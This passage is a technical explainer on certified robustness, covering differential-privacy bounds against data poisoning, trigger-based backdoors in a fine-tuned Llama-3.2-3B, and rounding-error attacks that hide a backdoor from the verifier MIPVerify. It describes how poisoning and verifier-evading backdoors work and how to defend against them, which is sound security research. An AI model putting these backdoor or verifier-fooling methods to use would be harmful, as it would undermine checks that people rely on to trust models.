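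Suppose the random noise in the clinic's private training leaves a 95 per cent chance that the model diagnoses a certain patient correctly. Four changed records can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 7.4. If we apply this limit to the probability of a correct diagnosis, which the attacker wants to lower, it allows a fall to 0.95/7.4, or 13 per cent. Applying it to the probability of an error gives a much better guarantee. That probability can rise from 5 per cent to at most 37 per cent, so the diagnosis is still correct at least 63 per cent of the time. With six changed records, the bound on the error probability reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer rules out an error every time.

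DP-SGD's nonzero δ weakens the bound slightly, and a large ε weakens it far more. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, the bound allows one added sequence to multiply an outcome's probability by about 7.4, and this factor grows with each further sequence. The bound is therefore useless against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Real attacks may do much less damage than the bound allows. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. They poisoned some of the 67,349 training sentences by inserting the trigger "cf" and assigning the attacker's chosen label. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the trigger worked.

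| Poisoned sentences | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned sentences but had little effect when there were 3,367. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from about 96 per cent to 94 per cent at ε = 8 and to between 88 and 90 per cent at ε = 1.

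The protection against 67 poisoned sentences was measured in an audit and is not certified. If the trigger worked 1 per cent of the time after clean training, the bound at ε = 1 would allow it to work every time after only five changes. A better attack might therefore need far fewer than 673 sentences. Earlier studies cited by Waheed and colleagues disagree about the benefit. One found private models more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones. Another, which used values of ε too large to certify anything, attributed the protection to clipping alone.

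### From private records to robust inputs

PixelDP, an early image defence by Lecuyer and colleagues, applies the definition of differential privacy to a model's input. It treats an image as the dataset and a small change to its pixels as a change to one record. The classifier adds noise while processing the image, so such a change can alter its average score for each class by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small δ.

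Suppose the classifier gives "at risk" an average score of 0.8 and "healthy" 0.2, with ε = 0.5 for the allowed change and a negligible δ. An attacker cannot lower the "at risk" score below 0.8/e^0.5 ≈ 0.49 or raise the "healthy" score above 0.2 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.33, so the answer stays "at risk". In practice, the program estimates the average scores from many noisy runs, as in randomized smoothing.

PixelDP's noise limits the effect of pixels in a new image, so it does not protect the privacy of the training data, despite its name. DP-SGD does this by adding noise that limits the effect of records during training. Ma and colleagues also point out that test-time defences based on differential privacy need randomised predictions, whereas their own poisoning bound needs randomness only in training.

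### A design with all three guarantees

Suppose the clinic wants a classifier for scans that resists altered inputs and poisoned records and also keeps its patients' records private. It could combine partition voting, DP-SGD and randomized smoothing as follows:

1. Divide the training records among 50 parts, as in ordinary partition voting.
2. Train one model on each part with DP-SGD, using noisy copies of the scans. For each scan, average the gradients of its copies before clipping, so that the scan still counts as one record. Duddu and colleagues' survey describes a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues that does this.
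3. Apply randomized smoothing to each finished model.
4. Let the 50 smoothed models vote on each new scan.

The privacy guarantee holds for all 50 models together. Each record is used to train only one of them, so if every training run has ε = 2, the whole set also has ε = 2 with respect to adding or removing a patient's only record. Smoothing and voting use no training records, so they leave ε unchanged.

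Partition voting needs repeatable training, while DP-SGD needs unpredictable noise. The clinic can satisfy both by fixing a random seed for each model before training and keeping the seeds secret. A poisoned record then still affects only one model, and outsiders cannot predict the noise. An auditor who repeats the training would need the seeds, so the clinic must either trust the auditor not to publish them or use a zero-knowledge proof instead.

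Combining smoothing with voting also gives a joint certificate against poisoned records and altered scans, though in a different way from Rose and Oprea's method. Suppose 40 of 50 models label a scan "at risk", and 36 of those 40 have a certified radius of at least 0.5. If an attacker changes the scan by up to 0.5, at least 36 models still vote "at risk" and at most 14 vote otherwise. Each inserted or deleted training record can then change one more vote. After ten such changes "at risk" still wins by 26 to 24, but an eleventh could produce a tie. To keep the total chance of a false certificate at 0.1 per cent, the clinic can allow each of the 50 smoothing certificates a 0.002 per cent chance of error.

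The table shows what happens to each guarantee at each step, and what would happen if the clinic later fine-tuned all the models on the full set of records.

| Step | Privacy | Poisoning | Altered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the records | No guarantee yet | Each record can affect one model | No certificate yet |
| Train with DP-SGD | Guarantee holds for all 50 models | Each record can still affect only one model | No certificate yet |
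| Smooth and vote | Unchanged | Certified for each scan | Certified for each scan |
| Fine-tune on all records without DP-SGD | Lost | Lost, because one record can affect every model | Must be computed again |

Choosing settings can cause the same problem. If the clinic uses all its records to choose a learning rate for the 50 models, one poisoned record could affect every model through that choice, and the privacy calculation would have to include the choice as well.

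The main drawback is probably lower accuracy. With 50 models, each batch has one-fiftieth as many records if the sampling probability stays the same. The noise needed for a given ε also stays the same, so it is 50 times larger relative to the number of records in the batch. Voting averages out some of the resulting errors, but each model also learns from much less data. Certification is slow too, because running 10,000 noisy copies of a scan through each model takes 500,000 runs.

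Duddu and colleagues found no earlier work that combined more than two defences. They tested five combinations of three, but none contained more than one of the protections the clinic wants. Their measurements of individual defences give some idea of the loss in accuracy. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images in per cent.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 80.3 |
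| Adversarial training | 86.9 | 73.4 |
| DP-SGD (ε = 1.36 and 2.89) | 86.8 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data to remove backdoors | 89.4 | 79.0 |

If the losses from adversarial training and DP-SGD added up, the combined loss would be about 8 points on Fashion-MNIST and 13 on UTKFace. The real loss could be larger, since a 2022 study by Hayes and colleagues, which the survey also cites, found that models generalise worse when training combines the two. Neither estimate includes the loss from dividing the data into 50 parts.

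The clinic could recover some accuracy by starting from a model trained on public images and using its own records only for private fine-tuning. The survey cites two studies in which this improved the balance between privacy and robustness. But the certificates against poisoning would then cover only the clinic's records. If the public model contained a backdoor, all 50 models could inherit it, and the vote would not protect against it.

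A clinic with too little data to divide could train one private model and rely on Ma and colleagues' bound. That bound applies to any set of models, including the set that lacks a robustness certificate for a particular scan. If clean training gives a correct and certified answer for the scan 95 per cent of the time, four changed records can raise the failure rate from 5 to at most 37 per cent, with ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ. This guarantee is much weaker than that of a vote that withstands ten changes, but the model can learn from all the records.

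## How can a correct proof still leave a system insecure?

A correct proof protects a system only if its assumptions hold for that system. The proof may treat numbers as exact when the deployed model rounds them, or come from a verifier with a bug. It may also cover only certain changes, when real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those, or cover inputs other than the one the model has just received.

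### Sums that depend on their order

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but in a deployed network, as in training, rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example with three terms:

10^20 + 2020 − 10^20

The correct answer is 2020. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10^20 are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 to 10^20 changes nothing, and subtracting 10^20 then leaves 0. A computer that does the subtraction first gets 2020.

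Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute claims made by MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They started with images that MIPVerify had declared robust:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just declares it robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted copy with the lowest margin, which is now almost zero.
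3. Change patches of that copy at random, in steps of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value, until rounding errors push the margin below zero.

They tried the attack on 64 images, half handwritten digits and half from CIFAR-10, with five ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics processors. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. In 32 of the successful cases, the network used a fast algorithm called Winograd, which makes larger rounding errors.

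The attack needs an image that the verifier can only just certify, so most certificates for ordinary photographs are probably safe from it. Loose bounds also helped block the attack, since CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones.

### A backdoor that the verifier misses

A supplier who designs the network can do far more damage. Zombori and colleagues added a backdoor to a digit classifier. When the top left pixel has a value above 0.05, the backdoor changes the answer to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image.

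When the trigger is present, one unit computes 10^17 − 10^17 + 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which turns the backdoor on. The solver inside MIPVerify adds the terms in a different order and gets 0, so the backdoor stays off in its calculation.

The researchers used MIPVerify to check changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a range that easily includes the trigger. According to MIPVerify, an attacker could cause an error on 4.38 per cent of the test images, the same as for the original network, but the true figure was 100 per cent.

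A weight of 10^17 would look suspicious, but a supplier can reach a number of similar size by multiplying ordinary weights over many layers. With 20 layers, an average weight of about 6.5 is enough.

Zombori and colleagues also defended against this attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two huge terms then no longer cancel exactly, and the difference between them is much larger than the 1. This disables the backdoor about half the time. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but MIPVerify detected it on 98.3 per cent of test images. The network's accuracy did not change. Other numerical attacks may need other defences.

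### The network that actually runs

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. But the deployed network may round differently from the one in the proof. For example, adding 1 to 2^30 and then subtracting 2^30 gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit. A supplier can use such differences to build a network that behaves as certified at full precision but flips its answers in a particular deployment environment. This misleads even sound verifiers based on bound propagation, because the network they analyse is robust.

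Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding errors. A network's scores can be multiplied by any factor, and its rounding errors grow with them.

One proposed solution is to use networks whose weights and intermediate values are all multiples of fixed steps. If every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and rounding errors always stay below 0.005, the program can remove the errors by rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01. The verifier and the deployed network then compute exactly the same answers. As of 2020, researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

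### How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which of two verifiers is right when they disagree. Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. In the small network used earlier to explain interval bounds, the lowest margin in a box was 2*x*₁ − 1.5, at the smallest permitted *x*₁. If the smallest permitted *x*₁ is 0.7500001, the margin stays above zero and the network is robust. But with a tolerance of one millionth, a tool could submit *x*₁ = 0.7499995, where the margin is negative. Ladner and colleagues explain that the judges could in principle have had to count both the proof of robustness and the counterexample as correct.

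Since 2026, the submitted input has had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software and check the output:

- If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any claimed proof.
- If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof.

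Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The organisers' own software also rounds, so a borderline counterexample might fail on a different machine.

### Rounding and timing in privacy noise

Rounding can also break a privacy guarantee whose proof assumes that noise can take any real value. Suppose the clinic's computer keeps three significant digits, and the clinic adds noise to a count that is 1 if a certain patient is in its data and 0 if she is not. If the count is 0, the published result is the noise itself, which might be 0.00213. If the count is 1, the same result would require noise of −0.99787, but the computer can only store this as −0.998, which gives 0.002. Anyone who sees 0.00213 therefore knows that the patient is not in the data, whatever ε the proof states.

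Real computers usually keep seven or sixteen digits, so the gaps are much smaller, but an attacker who sees every digit can still look for them. Whole-number noise, such as SampCert's, avoids the problem because both counts can produce the same results.

The time a program takes can also reveal the noise. A program can draw whole-number noise by flipping a simulated coin until it lands heads and counting the flips. Larger values take longer, so an attacker with a precise clock can estimate the noise and subtract it. The privacy proof covers the published number but not the time it took to compute. The program can prevent this attack by taking the same time for every value.

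Both attacks are most practical against services that answer individual queries. They are probably harder to use against a trained model, because its weights combine the noise from thousands of updates.

### Bugs in verifiers

A coding error can completely void a proof's guarantee, as the miscalculated noise in backpropagation clipping did. Verifiers have bugs too. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier Marabou marked every case as proved in one VNN-COMP 2023 benchmark, a set of image transformers. Those results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, but no other tool had found a counterexample that would have contradicted them.

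Zhou and colleagues find such bugs by planting counterexamples. They train a network to misclassify one chosen point in the box by a small margin, and use adversarial training to make it resist attacks everywhere else. They discard any planted point that a stronger attack can find, because most verifiers attack the network first and would not reach the proof stage if the attack succeeded. A verifier that claims a proof despite the planted point has a bug. The benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues report that VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of it.

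Developers also need cases that are certain to be robust. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks whose robustness follows from their design. For example, the expression

5 + ReLU(0.8 − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1.2)

equals 5 for every *x* from 0.8 to 1.2. Any network that receives only this number must give the same answer throughout that range, however large and complicated it is.

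Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on 225 cases proven to be robust. Several verifiers reported false counterexamples, mostly because of numerical tolerances. In a separate test on networks known not to be robust, a popular verifier wrongly reported proofs of robustness because it mishandled conditions joined by "or". Its developers have since fixed the bug.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes another approach, running verification tools on large numbers of generated programs. This led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. But the author is not fully convinced that such bugs are dangerous in practice. That doubt is reasonable when nobody is trying to exploit the bugs, but it is less reassuring when a dishonest supplier can design a model around a verifier's known weakness, as Zombori and colleagues demonstrated.

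Some tools analyse the code that runs the network, including its rounding, instead of an idealised formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 neural network programs, allowing 15 minutes for each. Most verdicts were inconclusive and 3 per cent were wrong. One tool, CBMC, wrongly classified 121 programs as unsafe.

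### Verifying the verifier

Researchers can also prove that a verifier's rules are correct. Until recently they did this by hand for each new method. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which automates these proofs. A developer writes the rules for bounding each operation in a special language, and a solver checks that each rule always gives valid bounds.

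For instance, the correct upper line for ReLU(*z*) is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). If a developer wrote *uz*/(*u* − *l*) instead, then for *l* = −1, *u* = 1 and *z* = 1 the upper bound would be 0.5, although ReLU(1) is 1. The solver would find this error.

A rule that passes ProveSound's check is valid for networks of any size and layout, because the check uses a symbolic network that represents every place where the rule could apply. But ProveSound checks only the mathematical rules. The libraries that implement them are large, and a bug or rounding error there can still produce a false certificate.

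Some verifiers produce a proof of each answer that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier itself. Zhou and colleagues note that this currently works only with particular verifiers.

### Certificates for wrong answers

Even a valid certificate can easily be misread. Cullen and colleagues argue that the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, though papers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the model's current answer is wrong, the nearest different answer may be the right one.

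Suppose the clinic's model labels patients of a certain age "at risk" above 80 kg. An attacker records an 81 kg patient's weight as 78 kg, so the model labels the patient "healthy". The clinic can correctly certify that no change of less than 2 kg to the recorded weight would alter this label, but the certificate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the record.

The certificate is more useful if the clinic knows the attacker's limit. If the attacker can misstate a weight by at most 1.5 kg, the clinic can require a certified radius of at least 1.5 kg for every record. The patient's true weight then lies within the certified range, so it would have produced the same answer. In the example, the attacker could lower the recorded weight only to 79.5 kg, which is too close to the boundary to meet this requirement.

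Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate proves a model's answer stays the same when the input changes within a known limit, but they point out that the answer may be wrong. A model that labels every patient "healthy" would get a certificate of unlimited radius for each of them, including those who are sick.

Certified accuracy deals with this problem in evaluations by counting only correct predictions on labelled data, so the constant model would get no credit for patients who are at risk. Researchers also normally start from unaltered test images, so the usual reading of the radius is right. The guarantee therefore holds for clean inputs within the stated threat model, but the clinic does not know a new patient's correct label or whether the record is clean.

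Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, because someone who knows the certified radius can skip searching inside it and start with a larger change. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This may slow down an outsider, but most guarantees assume an attacker who has the model and can compute the radius without help. The certificate remains valid even when an attacker knows the radius.

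A more practical danger may be overconfidence. If a clinic takes "certified" to mean "secure", it may drop other protections that it still needs.

### Proving the wrong property

The usual certificates cover small changes to pixel values, mainly because these are easy to define, but attackers can make other changes. Moving a black-and-white picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable to a person, yet it can change the values along its edges by the full 255 steps, far outside a certified limit of 8 steps. A spammer can rewrite a message completely, since it does not have to resemble an earlier one.

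A small change to an input can also change the correct answer. Suppose the right diagnosis changes when a patient's blood sugar reaches 7.0, and the model correctly labels a patient with a reading of 6.8 "healthy". A certificate with a radius of 0.5 guarantees that the model would also label a patient with a reading of 7.2 "healthy", which is wrong. The prediction at 6.8 still counts towards certified accuracy. Better training cannot fix this, because no model that is correct at 6.8 can satisfy the certificate and also be correct at 7.2.

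A model shows excessive invariance when it keeps its answer despite a change that alters the true class. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more likely than ordinary ones to do this. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues showed that certified models have the same problem. They changed images slightly so that people saw a different class, but the models provably kept their original answers.

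A smaller radius reduces the risk, but the safe size varies from image to image, and finding it requires knowing where the true classes meet.

### Inputs nobody has tested

A certificate for a test image does not cover the next image a user submits. If a network has 66 per cent certified accuracy on 10,000 test images, its rate on new images from the same source is probably between 65 and 67 per cent, provided nobody used the test images to tune it. A new camera or a different group of patients could change the rate. A 66 per cent rate also gives little protection against an attacker who can pick an image from the other 34 per cent.

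The clinic can instead run the verifier on each scan as it arrives. Waiting most of a minute for a proof, as with the MTL-IBP networks, might be acceptable for a medical scan but not for a program that filters network traffic. The clinic would also need a procedure for scans that fail verification, such as sending them to a doctor. An attacker could then overwhelm the doctors by altering many scans just enough to make them fail verification.

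Some Lipschitz networks guarantee what Cullen and colleagues call global robustness, which covers future inputs too. If two inputs are within a stated distance of each other, the model either gives them the same label or abstains on at least one of them. For example, the clinic's model could answer "healthy" below 79 kg and "at risk" above 81 kg, and abstain in between. No patient could then move from one label to the other by misstating their weight by 2 kg or less.

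Computing this guarantee can take a tenth or less of the time randomized smoothing needs, but it works with fewer kinds of network, and the certified distances are often smaller. The guarantee also does not make the labels correct, so a patient who is at risk at 75 kg would still be labelled "healthy".
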